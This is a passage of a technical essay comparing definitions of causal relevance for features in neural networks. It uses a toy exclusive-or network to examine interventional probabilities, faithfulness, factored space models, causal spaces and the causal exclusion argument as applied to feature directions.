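In the observed values, y = 0 is three times as probable when h2 = 1 as when h2 = 0. Intervening to set h2 to 1 rather than 0 doesn't change the probability, because y is 0 on exactly one input either way. That input is a = 0, b = 0 when we set h2 to 0, and a = 1, b = 1 when we set it to 1. By the but-for test, h2 = 1 is a cause of y = 0 on the input a = 1, b = 1, but averaging over the inputs hides this dependence.

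The probabilities observed without intervening limit the possible values of P(y = 1 | do(h2 = 0)). Setting h2 to 0 changes nothing on inputs where it is already 0, so P(y = 1 | do(h2 = 0)) must be at least P(y = 1 and h2 = 0), which is 1/2. Galles and Pearl prove this inequality for causal models in general. The same reasoning applied to outputs other than 1 gives an upper limit of 3/4. The difference between the limits is the probability that the intervention changes h2, so it is small for a feature that almost always has the imposed value already.

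Changing the input distribution also affects the two kinds of probability differently. Suppose the input a = 1, b = 1 has probability p and the other three inputs each have probability (1 − p)/3. The observed probability of y = 1 given h2 = 0 is 2/3 for any p below 1. The interventional probability is 2(1 − p)/3, which falls from 2/3 towards 0 as p rises from 0 towards 1.

Predicting the output requires the observed probabilities if h2 is only monitored, and the interventional ones if h2 is overwritten. The interventional probabilities are also the natural choice for a claim that h2 causes something, but they have a weakness too.

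### Effects that cancel on average

Galles and Pearl define a probabilistic version of causal irrelevance alongside their stricter one. X is probabilistically irrelevant to Y given Z if

P(y | do(Z = z), do(X = x)) = P(y | do(Z = z), do(X = x′))

for all values x, x′, y and z. Without the do's, this would be the ordinary definition of statistical independence given Z. The stricter definition requires that changing X never changes Y on any input, whereas this one allows changes that balance out.

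The effects of an intervention can cancel out completely across inputs. Let U be a fair coin, and let Y be 1 exactly when X matches U. Whether we set X to 0 or 1, Y is 1 with probability 1/2, because U matches X half the time. Changing X always flips Y but doesn't change the probability that Y = 1, so X is probabilistically irrelevant to Y.

Galles and Pearl also use this model to show that Y = 1 can be more probable without an intervention than under any setting of X. Without an intervention, X copies U, so Y is certain to be 1. Observed probabilities can't behave like this, because P(Y = 1) is a weighted average of its conditional probabilities given each value of X and must lie between them.

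The exclusive-or network is another example. With a set to 0, y equals b, and with a set to 1, y equals 1 − b. If b is a fair coin, y = 1 has probability 1/2 under both settings, so a is probabilistically irrelevant to y, even though changing a flips y on every input. In the same network, if b is 1 on 90% of inputs, the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and a looks highly relevant.

Cancellation can also make two interventions together look weaker than one alone. Suppose two units x and w each copy a fair coin u, and y is 1 when an odd number of x, w and u are 1. If we set only x, then w and u still agree and cancel, so y equals x. Similarly, if we set only w, y equals w. But if we set both, y depends on the coin and is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever values we choose. Galles and Pearl use a model that behaves like this to show that X and W can each affect the probability of Y even when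 changing both together does not. A researcher who patched x and w together would see no average effect on y.

To exclude such cases, Galles and Pearl add an assumption they call stability. An irrelevance is stable if it still holds however we replace the model's functions with others that have the same arguments, and a model is stable if all its irrelevances are. The coin example isn't stable. If we replace its rule with "Y is 1 when X or U is 1", Y is certain to be 1 when we set X to 1, but has only a 1/2 probability of being 1 when we set X to 0. In a stable model, X is probabilistically irrelevant to Y given Z exactly when every route from X to Y passes through Z.

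Stability is a reasonable assumption when researchers don't know the functions and an exact balance would be a coincidence. It is less helpful for a trained network. Researchers already have the network's graph, so the theorem would only lead them back to the permissive result that nearly every upstream unit is relevant. Training can also produce an exact balance, so the balance need not be a coincidence. Any network that learns exclusive-or on evenly distributed inputs will have one, because the task is balanced.

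### Dependence given the true label

Some features are hard to set. To make a symmetric skin lesion asymmetric in a photograph, a researcher would have to redraw much of the picture, which would also change the lesion's area, colour and border. The researcher could do this in many ways, and each could affect a classifier differently. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) proposes a test that needs only observed values.

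The test relies on Reichenbach's common cause principle, which holds that if two variables are statistically dependent, one causes the other or something else causes both. A network's prediction can't cause a feature of the image, because the image comes first. So either the feature causes the prediction or the two have a common cause, and Reimers and colleagues take the true label to be the only candidate for a common cause. Pictures of boxes contain box-like patterns, and a good classifier calls them boxes, so the patterns and the predictions are dependent even if the classifier ignores most of the patterns. The test therefore holds the label fixed. If the feature and the prediction are still dependent, the feature counts as relevant.

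They first tried this on a network whose workings they could check. It had to distinguish noisy images of a box from those of a cross. Seven patterns of three by two pixels appeared in every box and in no cross, so any one of them was enough for the task. The network had a single filter of the same size, so it had to rely on one pattern, and it classified every test image correctly.

All seven patterns predicted the network's output almost perfectly, with r² (the share of variance explained) between 0.978 and 1.000. With the label held fixed, only the pattern in the network's filter was still significantly related to the output. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.384 to 0.980. The test works here because images within a class differ only in pixel noise, and the network's score varies with the noise in the pixels it uses.

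This test works only if the score varies within a class. In the exclusive-or network, the output equals the correct answer on every input. Once we hold the correct answer fixed, the output can't vary, so no feature can be related to it. By this test, a, b, h1 and h2 would all be irrelevant, as would every feature in any network whose output always equals the correct answer.

The assumption that the label is the only common cause is more doubtful for photographs than for boxes and crosses. Suppose that in each class, features a and b are each 0 in half the images and 1 in the other half, and that they agree in 90% of images because lighting affects both. Suppose also that the classifier's score equals a. Among images with the same label, the score is then 1 in 90% of those where b = 1 and in only 10% of those where b = 0. The test would count b as relevant, although the classifier never uses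 it.

This matters for the test's results on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. For one classifier, Reimers and colleagues found that an object's area was relevant to 73 classes, its vertical position to 51 and its horizontal position to 10. They concluded that the classifier's recognition of objects depends on their position. But an object that fills most of a picture must have its centre near the middle, so a classifier that responded only to size could appear to respond to position.

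The test also can't distinguish a feature from an invertible transformation of it, such as x from exp(x). Reimers and colleagues consider this unavoidable, and they are right for a single stored quantity, because setting exp(x) also sets x. The limitation is more serious inside a network. If a unit has an exact copy with an outgoing weight of 0, the test gives the same result for both, although overwriting the copy doesn't change the network's output.

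A negative result is even weaker evidence. On a set of bird photographs, the test found no evidence that a classifier used the yellow or white markings that ornithologists use to tell two sparrows apart, but the test used only 120 images. On MS COCO, area appeared irrelevant for toasters and hairdryers, which Reimers and colleagues suggest the network may recognise from context. Each of those objects appeared in fewer than 75 images, compared with 1,267 for the average class, so the test may have missed the dependence. Even unlimited data would not reveal a balanced effect like that of a in the exclusive-or network, because a and y are statistically independent.

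### Mutual information in a deterministic network

Researchers can also measure dependence in bits instead of testing for it. The mutual information between the input and a layer is the average reduction in uncertainty about one when we learn the other. When the layer takes finitely many values, the mutual information equals the layer's entropy (its uncertainty before we know the input) minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the input. In a deterministic network, the input determines the layer's value, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information equals the layer's entropy.

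For the exclusive-or network this number is meaningful. The pair (h1, h2) is (0, 0) with probability 1/4, (1, 0) with probability 1/2 and (2, 1) with probability 1/4, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for the input. The half bit lost is the information about which of a and b was 1 when only one of them was.

But a tiny change in a weight can change the mutual information a lot. If we change h1 to ReLU(a + 1.001b), the four inputs produce four different values of h1, and the mutual information rises to 2 bits, although no output changes by more than 0.001. In a large network with real-valued weights, different inputs almost always produce different activations in at least one unit of a layer. When they do, and there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, the layer has exactly 10 bits of information about the input, whether the network is trained or random.

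With continuous inputs, the mutual information is usually infinite. Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a unit copies it. Knowing the unit's value to one binary digit gives 1 bit about x, knowing it to ten binary digits gives 10 bits, and knowing it exactly gives infinitely many.

Researchers get finite values by grouping activations into bins or adding noise, but the bin width or noise level then largely determines the result. For the copying unit, bins of width 1/4 give 2 bits and bins of width 1/1,024 give 10. Adding uniform noise with a range of 1/4 gives about 2.2 bits, and with a range of 1/1,024 about 10. If the unit computes x/4 instead, all its values fall into one bin of width 1/4 and the estimate is 0 bits, even though the next layer could recover x exactly by multiplying by 4.

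This problem was central to a dispute about how networks learn. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby used binned activations to argue that layers lose information about the input late in training, and that this helps networks generalise. In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that the loss appeared with activation functions that flatten out at both ends, but generally not with ReLU. The flattening pushes many activations into the same bins. In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the true mutual information is constant or infinite in deterministic networks with strictly increasing activation functions. They added noise to the networks themselves, which makes the mutual information finite and a real property of the system, and traced the apparent loss to activations from the same class clustering together.

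A binned estimate is therefore better understood as measuring how tightly activations cluster at a chosen scale. Even at the right scale, it would not show that the network uses the information.

### Giving every state the same weight

One response to the dependence on a dataset is to ignore how often states occur. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, propose a measure of actual causation for systems of units that each have a finite number of states. It grew out of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. To find out how much A = 1 contributed to an output C = 1, they set A to 1, run through every combination of the other units' states with equal weight, and calculate how often C is 1. They then do the same with A also varying. The effect ratio is

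log₂(P(C = 1 with A set to 1) / P(C = 1 with A varying)).

Suppose two inputs A and B are both 1 and the output is 1. The effect ratios depend on the rule that connects them.

| The output is 1 when | A = 1 alone | A = 1 and B = 1 together |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is 1 | 0.415 bits | 0.415 bits |
| A and B are both 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| A and B match | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The "or" rule describes the saturating network with two-valued units, where the but-for test missed both causes. Here each unit raises the probability of the output from 3/4 to 1, so each has an effect. Setting both units raises it no further, so the pair doesn't count as having a further effect.

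The matching rule is the same as in the coin example. A alone has no effect, for the same reason that X was probabilistically irrelevant to Y. But Albantakis and colleagues also consider combinations of units, and the pair raises the probability of the output from 1/2 to 1. They count the pair as the cause, which seems right for a rule that only compares its two inputs. Considering combinations is therefore a better response to cancellation than assuming stability, though it requires checking many more candidates.

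To find the actual cause of an output, they work in the other direction and ask which earlier state the output makes more probable, again starting from equal weights. They allow each output only one actual cause, so under the "or" rule the cause is either A = 1 or B = 1, but nothing determines which. This becomes awkward for units with many inputs. They prove that if a unit switches on when at least k of its inputs are on, the actual cause of its being on is a set of exactly k active inputs. A unit with 100 active inputs and a threshold of 10 has about 1.7 × 10¹³ such sets, all equally good candidates.

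Albantakis and colleagues impose the probabilities rather than taking them from the data or the network, because they think that how likely a state was has no bearing on what it caused once it occurred. So under the "or" rule, A and B have the same effect on the output even if A = 1 is far more common. They mention related measures that use observed frequencies instead, and the choice makes a large difference. If A is 1 in 90% of cases and B is 1 in half, the effect ratio of each input under the "or" rule drops from 0.415 to 0.074 bits. Under the matching rule, if B is 1 in 90% of cases, the effect ratio of A = 1 rises from 0 to 0.85 bits.

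Equal weights remove the dependence on data but require a list of states. In the exclusive-or network, the input a = 1, b = 1 gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0. If h1 can be 0, 1 or 2 and h2 can be 0 or 1, two of the six combinations give y = 0, so the effect ratio for the pair is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If h1 can also be 3, two of eight combinations give y = 0 and the ratio rises to 2 bits, although h1 is never 3 on any input. Activations in real networks are not limited to a short list of values, so a researcher would have to choose the list.

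The researcher also has to choose which variables to keep fixed as background. In one example, the output is 1 if A and B are both 1 or if C is 1, and the actual values are A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. A = 1 has an effect if B is treated as a variable, because A can change the output when B is 1, but it has no effect if B is fixed at 0 as background.

### Noise in the causes of the inputs

Probabilities can also come from the process that generates the inputs. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, explain intrinsic contribution with a relay race. Runner A hands over the baton late, runner B hands it over later still, and runner C finishes late. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay that B added to A's.

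A neural network's input features may affect one another. For example, a patient's initial health may affect the choice of treatment, and a network may use both to predict recovery time. Saha and colleagues describe these relations with a structural causal model in which each input feature has its own independent noise term for whatever its modelled causes leave unexplained. The network's prediction is a fixed function of the features, and therefore of the noise terms. A feature's intrinsic contribution is the additional share of the prediction's variance that we can explain once we know that feature's noise term.

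The result depends on which noise terms we already know, so the method averages over different orders of learning them. One version averages over all orders, and the other only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In the exclusive-or network with independent fair inputs, both versions attribute half of the variance to a and half to b, because the input we learn first explains none of the variance and the input we learn second explains all of it.

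Suppose the inputs are related, so that a is still a fair coin but b differs from a on only 10% of inputs. If a causes b, the version that respects causal order requires us to learn a first. The probability of y = 1 is 0.1 whatever a is, so a gets no credit and b gets all of it. If b causes a, the credit goes to a. The network, the data and every intervention on the network are the same in both cases. Changing a feature can therefore reverse the output on every input even when this measure gives that feature no credit.

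The probabilities thus come from a model of the causal process behind the data. Saha and colleagues take the causal graph as given, assume that it leaves out no common causes, and train a further network to learn the noise terms from data. The two ways of averaging can disagree. On a dataset about criminal defendants, the version that respects causal order ranked recidivism as the most important feature, while the version that averages over all orders ranked it second. Two checks did not settle which ranking is right. Classifiers trained on single features performed almost equally well, and a reliability test, which measures how far the prediction moves when the less important features are set to zero, gave the two versions scores of 5.18 and 5.17.

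The method applies only to input features. Saha and colleagues leave the hidden layers out of their causal graph, and extending the definition to hidden units would make it trivial. A hidden unit in a deterministic network has no noise of its own and only passes on what it receives from earlier layers, so its intrinsic contribution would always be zero.

### Neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) focus mainly on hidden units and treat a neuron's activations as reasons that should change someone's beliefs. The researcher chooses a set of samples, such as labelled images, and a prior probability for each. The neuron's activation on a sample is how strongly it supports that sample being the actual one. To update on the neuron, the researcher multiplies each sample's probability by e raised to its activation on that sample, then rescales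 the results to sum to 1. This update multiplies a proposition's odds by some factor, and the neuron's strength as a reason for the proposition is half the natural logarithm of that factor.

In this example, the samples are the exclusive-or network's four inputs, with equal priors, and the proposition is that the correct answer is 1. The activations of h2 are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the update multiplies the probability of the last input by e, or about 2.72, before rescaling. The odds of the proposition start at 1 and become 2/(1 + 2.72), or 0.54. The strength is half of ln 0.54, or −0.31, so h2 is a reason against the answer 1. The output y is a reason for it, with a strength of 0.5.

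h1 has a strength of −0.22, despite its positive output weight, because it is largest on the input a = 1, b = 1, where the correct answer is 0. Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding up their activations, which gives −0.68 for h1 and h2 together. The layer as a whole therefore counts as a reason against the answer 1, even though the output depends only on this layer and counts as a reason for that answer. The unweighted sum ignores the sign and size of the output weights. For the same reason, an unused copy of h2 would also have a strength of −0.31.

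Reason strengths are therefore evidence about what a neuron's activity indicates, and interventions are needed to establish its effects. Hornischer and Leitgeb report several interventions, including one on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used film reviews to find the neurons that were the strongest reasons for and against positive sentiment, then had the model classify 500 other sentences. Where it had correctly answered "positive", they changed ten neurons in the last layer. They set each of the five strongest reasons for positivity to its mean minus five times its current value, and each of the five strongest reasons against it to its mean. This flipped 97.9% of those answers, and a similar intervention flipped 98.6% of the correct "negative" answers.

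The probabilities in the method represent someone's beliefs, and in the experiments they are usually uniform over samples that the researchers drew from a dataset. A neuron's strength as a reason for an answer depends on the mix of inputs that give each answer, but not on how common the answer is overall, because the measure compares the odds before and after the update. If a = 0, b = 0 becomes nine times as common as a = 1, b = 1, the strength of h2 shrinks from −0.31 to −0.08, and if a = 1, b = 1 never occurs, the strength is 0.

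Hornischer and Leitgeb use this dependence to measure fairness. For a network that predicts whether people earn more than a certain amount, they calculate how strongly the output supports a positive prediction under two priors, one restricted to men and one to women (or, more generally, to a privileged and an unprivileged group). The measure is the squared difference between the two strengths. The network's weights are the same in both calculations, so any difference comes from which people the researcher averages over.

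## Features that are fixed by other features

In the exclusive-or network, h1 determines h2 under any input distribution. The units compute h1 = ReLU(a + b) and h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), so h2 = ReLU(h1 − 1) on all four inputs, and this would hold even if a and b could be any numbers. h1 therefore determines y as well.

| h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

So h1 screens off h2 from y, although h2 has a weight of −2 in the formula for y. But h2 doesn't screen off h1 from y. If we know that h2 is 0, we can still use h1 to find out whether y is 0 or 1.

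### What the data leave open

Researchers who can only observe a system often try to recover its causal graph from the independences in their data. To do this they need to know which independences a graph implies, and they usually work this out with a rule called d-separation. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a variable on the path fixed blocks the path if it is an intermediate step (X → Z → Y) or a common cause (X ← Z → Y). A path through a common effect (X → C ← Y) is blocked unless C or something downstream of C is held fixed. A set of variables d-separates X from Y if holding the set fixed leaves every path between them blocked.

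The Markov condition is the assumption that d-separated variables are independent. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) states faithfulness as the assumption that if some variables screen off X from Y, then no causal link between X and Y bypasses those variables.

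The exclusive-or network violates faithfulness. No variable lies between h2 and y on the direct arrow, so no set of variables can block it, but h1 still screens off h2 from y. If we trusted faithfulness, we would conclude that h2 has no direct influence on y. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations, exclusive-or connections and cancelling paths among the ways faithfulness can fail. We have already seen the last two in the small networks. The independence of a and y disappears when the inputs are unbalanced, but h1 screens off h2 from y under any input distribution.

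An algorithm that assumes faithfulness will therefore delete real arrows. The widely used PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link whenever it finds variables that screen off one end from the other. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) works through the case X → Y → Z, where Y is a function of X. The algorithm removes the link between Y and Z because X screens off Y from Z, and the link between X and Z because Y screens off X from Z, which leaves Z with no causes. On h1, h2 and y, the algorithm would remove the link between h2 and y.

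Further runs would only repeat the three rows above, so more data would not help determine whether the output depends on h2. The formula y = h1·(2 − h1) fits those rows without using h2. A network that computed y this way would produce the same data, but overwriting h2 would not change its output.

An assumption about the form of the function can sometimes determine how y depends on each feature. If we know that y is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, the second row implies that h1 has a weight of 1, and the third then implies that h2 has a weight of −2. This works because h2 isn't proportional to h1. If h2 were always twice h1, the formulas y = h1 and y = 3·h1 − h2 would agree on every input, so the assumption wouldn't be enough to determine the weights.

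Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, study when observations can separate contributions in linear models. They note that when some variables fix others, d-separation still implies independence, but independence doesn't always imply d-separation. Their method measures the effect of a possible cause by using a source of variation that feeds into that cause and no other candidate. In the exclusive-or network, neither h1 nor h2 has such a source, since a and b feed into both. They also note that if one of two variables fixes the other, observations of a linear model can't reveal which is the cause. Neither h1 nor h2 causes the other, because overwriting one leaves the other unchanged.

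Interpretability researchers can read the graph from the weights, so they don't have to infer it. But the problem still affects definitions of relevance, because any definition that uses only the joint distribution of the activations must give the same result for a network that uses h2 and one that ignores it.

*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that faithfulness can fail among the components of a vector and still hold between whole vectors. In a network, however, treating the hidden layer as a single variable doesn't restore faithfulness, because the input fixes the whole layer and so screens it off from the output.

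### Factored space models

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) argue in *Factored space models* that causal graphs are the wrong tool when some variables are functions of others. Let X be a list of numbers, Y their mean, and Z the mean plus independent noise. X adds no information about Z once we know Y, and Y adds none once we know X. In any graph, the two corresponding d-separations would imply that X and Y together are unrelated to Z, which is false, so no graph has exactly the right d-separations. An older extension called D-separation (with a capital D) allows for variables fixed by their parents, but it doesn't cover this case. It also misses the case of h2, whose parents are a and b, because we can't tell from h1 which of a and b was 1.

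Their alternative starts with a list of independent factors and defines every variable as a function of them. For the exclusive-or network, the factors are a and b. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors from which we can compute it. The history of a is {a}, and the histories of h1, h2 and y are all {a, b}. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories have no factor in common.

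Conditioning can make independent factors depend on each other. If we learn that two coins landed the same way up, the result of the first depends on the result of the second. The history of a variable given some condition must therefore also include any factor that the condition makes dependent on those already in it. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value don't overlap.

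The main theorem is that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are statistically independent given Z for every choice of probabilities that keeps the factors independent. This deals well with the balanced effect of a. When a and b are fair coins, a and y are statistically independent, but their histories share a, so they are structurally dependent. The theorem then guarantees that a and y are statistically dependent for some other probabilities of a and b.

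Once h1 is fixed, h2 and y are constants. If h1 is 0 or 2, only one input is possible. If h1 is 1, the input is either a = 0, b = 1 or a = 1, b = 0, and h2 is 0 and y is 1 for both. We need no factors to compute a constant, so both histories are empty in every case, and h2 and y are structurally independent given h1.

That is a correct description of the data, and d-separation couldn't provide it. But it doesn't depend on the weight of −2, so it isn't the relevance we wanted. A variable in this framework is a function of the factors, so h2 and an unused copy of it with an outgoing weight of 0 are the same variable, and no criterion based on these two factors can distinguish them.

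Histories also don't preserve the order of the layers. Garrabrant and colleagues define X as before Y if the history of Y contains the history of X. The input a is strictly before y, but h1, h2 and y have the same history, so each of these three counts as before the other two.

We could instead choose factors using a method from Garrabrant and colleagues, which builds a factored space from a causal graph by giving each variable one factor for every combination of its parents' values. Each factor's value is the value the variable would take if its parents had that combination. If h1 can be 0, 1 or 2 and h2 can be 0 or 1, the exclusive-or network needs 16 factors: one each for a and b, four each for h1 and h2, and six for y. In this space h2 and y are structurally dependent given h1, because structural independence between the graph's variables now matches d-separation.

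However, the formulas fix 14 of the 16 factors, so these never vary in the actual network. To count them as sources of variation, we have to suppose that the network could have had other formulas, much as Galles and Pearl did when they defined stability. The result is also as permissive as before, because every arrow in the graph counts. Garrabrant and colleagues mention interpretability as a use that interests them but don't develop it, so they don't say which factors a researcher should choose for a trained network.

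### Causal spaces and counterfactual spaces

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 post in a series about choosing between rival circuits, recommends factored space models and two other frameworks. Its experiment treats a circuit in a toy network as one component and the rest of the network as its environment, then swaps each between a clean and a corrupted run. Several circuits got perfect scores for restoring or disrupting the output on their own, but one circuit did better than the others when the experiment tested what the environment could do without it. Versions of that circuit with the same units but different connections all scored the same.

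The post then argues that determinism "breaks d-separation", since each neuron is a function of the layer below and so no faithful graph exists. This is right about faithfulness, but it matters less for the post's own experiment, because patching uses the network's functions to compute what happens after an overwrite, and that computation doesn't assume faithfulness. Only researchers who infer causal arrows from statistical independences need the assumption.

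The post recommends causal spaces because the meaningful variables in a language model are unknown. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (2023) introduced causal spaces, and *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) developed them further. A causal space has a probability distribution P over all combinations of values. For every set of variables and every way of setting them, it also has a distribution, called a causal kernel, that gives the probabilities after that intervention. The two axioms are that setting nothing leaves P unchanged, and that variables we set have the values we gave them.

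A structural causal model derives the effects of interventions from its equations, whereas a causal space takes them as given. A causal space can therefore distinguish the exclusive-or network from the one that computes y = h1·(2 − h1). P is the same for both, but when we set h1 and h2 to 1, the first network returns −1 and the second returns 1. We still have to find these values by intervening or reading the formulas. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* concedes that existing frameworks are better at expressing the assumptions needed to infer causes from observations.

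Park and Zhou say that setting a variable has an *active* causal effect on an event if it changes the event's probability from what it was without any intervention. In the exclusive-or network, y = 0 has probability 1/2 without intervention and 1/4 if we set h2 to either 0 or 1. Setting h2 therefore has an active causal effect on y = 0, even though comparing the two settings with each other showed no effect.

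An effect can also be *dormant*, appearing only when we set other variables too. For example, setting a alone leaves the probability of y = 1 at 1/2, and so does setting b alone to 1, but setting a to 0 and b to 1 together raises it to 1, so a has a dormant effect. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, note that this classification depends on which variables the space includes. If we left b out, a would have no causal effect. Active effects don't depend on the choice of variables in this way.

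Park and Zhou also define the effects of events, such as a text being about politics, so researchers need not first choose a map from raw variables to meaningful ones. This is appealing for features that no single neuron stores, but the definition is very permissive, because an event has an active effect if at least one state in it does. Suppose we add the unused unit h3 = ReLU(a), with an outgoing weight of 0, to the exclusive-or network and intervene by setting all three hidden units. The event h3 = 1 includes the state h1 = 1, h2 = 0, h3 = 1, which lowers the probability of y = 0 from 1/2 to 0. The event therefore has an active effect, although h3 does not affect the output. We can avoid this by setting h3 alone, because h3 is one of the space's variables. A direction in a layer is not one of those variables, so we would have to set the neurons, and nearly every event would then have an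 active effect because some state in it does.

A counterfactual space contains two or more worlds, with a joint probability distribution that fixes how much they share. At one extreme the worlds are independent, and at the other they are synchronised, so that what happens in one determines what happens in the others. An intervention in one world can't change the probabilities in another.

Suppose h2 was 1 in the actual world, and we ask what y would have been if h2 had been 0. The answer depends on what the actual and counterfactual worlds have in common, and on whether we observe that h2 is 0 or set it to 0.

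| | h2 observed to be 0 | h2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Same input in both worlds | undefined (0/0) | y = 2 |
| Independent inputs | y = 1 with probability 2/3 | y = 1 with probability 1/2 |

The undefined entry corresponds to the familiar problem of determinism, and the entry y = 2 corresponds to the but-for test. The framework can express all four questions in one notation, but the researcher has to decide which one to ask. The post recommends the framework for activation patching, which involves two runs. Because the axioms forbid causal effects across worlds, we can't model a patch as a causal link from the clean run to the corrupted one. We have to read the value in the clean run and set it in the corrupted run as an ordinary intervention.

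### Directions and the neurons that fix them

Although h1 determines h2, the computer stores them separately, so a researcher can overwrite h2 alone. This isn't possible for a feature that is a direction in activation space, because its value is calculated from the values of the neurons. Suppose a layer has three neurons, n1, n2 and n3, the feature is f = n1 + n2 + n3, and the model refuses a request when f is greater than 2. On a prompt where the neurons have the values 2, 1 and 0, f is 3 and the model refuses. A researcher can't change f without changing at least one of the three neurons.

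Philosophers have long discussed the same relation between mental states and brain states. The conclusion of Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is that mental properties cause nothing if they depend on physical properties without being identical to them. Applied to f, the argument has five premises.

1. f can't change unless some neuron changes. In philosophical terms, f *supervenes* on the neurons.
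2. f = 3 isn't the same state as (2, 1, 0), since (1, 1, 1) also gives f = 3.
3. The state (2, 1, 0) is sufficient for the refusal.
4. If one state is a sufficient cause of an outcome, no other state at that time also causes it, unless the two are independent causes, like Suzy's and Billy's rocks.
5. f = 3 and (2, 1, 0) are not independent in this way.

It follows that f = 3 did not cause the refusal. The first two premises are true by the definition of f, and the first makes the fifth hard to deny. The third is also true in a deterministic network, at least if a state can be a cause. A defender of feature directions therefore has to reject the fourth premise.

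There are good reasons to reject the argument that the direction f = n1 + n2 + n3 causes nothing because the neurons fix its value. The same argument would show that n1 causes nothing. Let g = n1 − n2 and k = n2 − n3. Then n1 = (f + 2g + k)/3, so the three directions fix every neuron just as the neurons fix every direction. The computer stores n1 and not f, but this does not exempt n1 from the argument, because electrical states of the chip fix the stored number and the argument would exclude n1 in favour of those states.

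Kim also claimed that the argument relies on an intuitive understanding of causation. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* reports three experiments that found little support for this. Participants were willing to call both a higher-level property and the states that realise it causes of the same effect, and didn't find this kind of overdetermination problematic. Intuitions don't settle what causation is, but they can't support the fourth premise if people don't have them.

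### Exclusion without the exclusion premise

Michael Baumgartner argued in 2010 that Woodward's theory of causation excludes higher-level causes even without the fourth premise, although the theory seems to offer a way out by defining causation only in terms of what happens when we intervene. On Woodward's original conditions, an intervention on f can influence the refusal only through f. But anything that changes f also changes a neuron, and the neurons influence the refusal directly. So no manipulation of f counts as an intervention on it, and without a possible intervention f can't be a cause. Requiring researchers to hold all other variables fixed gives the same result, since f can't change while the neurons stay the same.

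*Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) recounts how Alexander Gebharter reached a similar conclusion from causal graphs. The reasoning resembles the case of h1 and h2. The neurons fix f, so they screen off f from the refusal, and a graph built from independences can omit the arrow from f. But in this example f also screens off the neurons, because once we know f, knowing their individual values doesn't help us predict whether the model refuses. If screening off were enough to exclude f, it would exclude the neurons too, and the refusal would have no cause in that layer. This is the same error that the PC algorithm produced with X, Y and Z.

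Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that properties can be causes even when they supervene on other properties without being identical to them. It makes sense to hold a common cause fixed because it can vary separately from the feature, but not to hold fixed the neurons that make up f, because f cannot change unless they do. He therefore amends the definition so that the conditions about other routes to the effect, and the instruction to hold other variables fixed, no longer apply to variables on which f supervenes. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, accepts that revised definitions of this kind are compatible with higher-level causes.

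With the amendment, a researcher can intervene on f by changing neurons. Lowering n2 from 1 to 0 reduces f from 3 to 2, and the model no longer refuses, so f is a cause of the refusal. But the amended definition can count too many features as causes. A second model refuses when n1 is greater than 1 and ignores n2 and n3. The table shows two ways of lowering f to 2.

| Neurons after the change | f | First model | Second model |
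|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | doesn't refuse | refuses |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | doesn't refuse | doesn't refuse |

In the second model, lowering f by changing n1 stops the refusal. The definition requires only that some possible intervention on f changes the outcome, so f counts as a cause in this model too, even though n1 alone produces the effect.

We could require the outcome to be the same no matter how the neurons produce the new value of f. The first model meets this requirement, but the second doesn't. The requirement is reasonable but strict, because later layers in a large network usually depend on the same neurons in many other ways, so few directions will meet it exactly. A researcher who adds a fixed vector to the activations tests only one of the many ways to change f. In the first model, adding 1 to each neuron changes f without changing g or k, while adding 3 to n1 changes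 f by the same amount but also changes g. To prefer one of these interventions, the researcher has to decide which other directions to hold fixed.

### The right amount of detail

In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and she pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at any other shade of red, so Yablo regards its redness as the better candidate for the cause. Scarlet and red don't compete as causes of the peck, because being scarlet is one way of being red. This replies directly to the fourth premise, since (2, 1, 0) is likewise one way for f to be 3.

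For the first model, which refuses when f is greater than 2, the candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate cause | Does it guarantee refusal? | Does refusal require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons are exactly (2, 1, 0) | yes | no, (1, 1, 1) also leads to refusal |
| f = 3 | yes | no, f = 4 also leads to refusal |
| f is greater than 2 | yes | yes |
| f is greater than 1 | no, f = 2 is not enough | yes |

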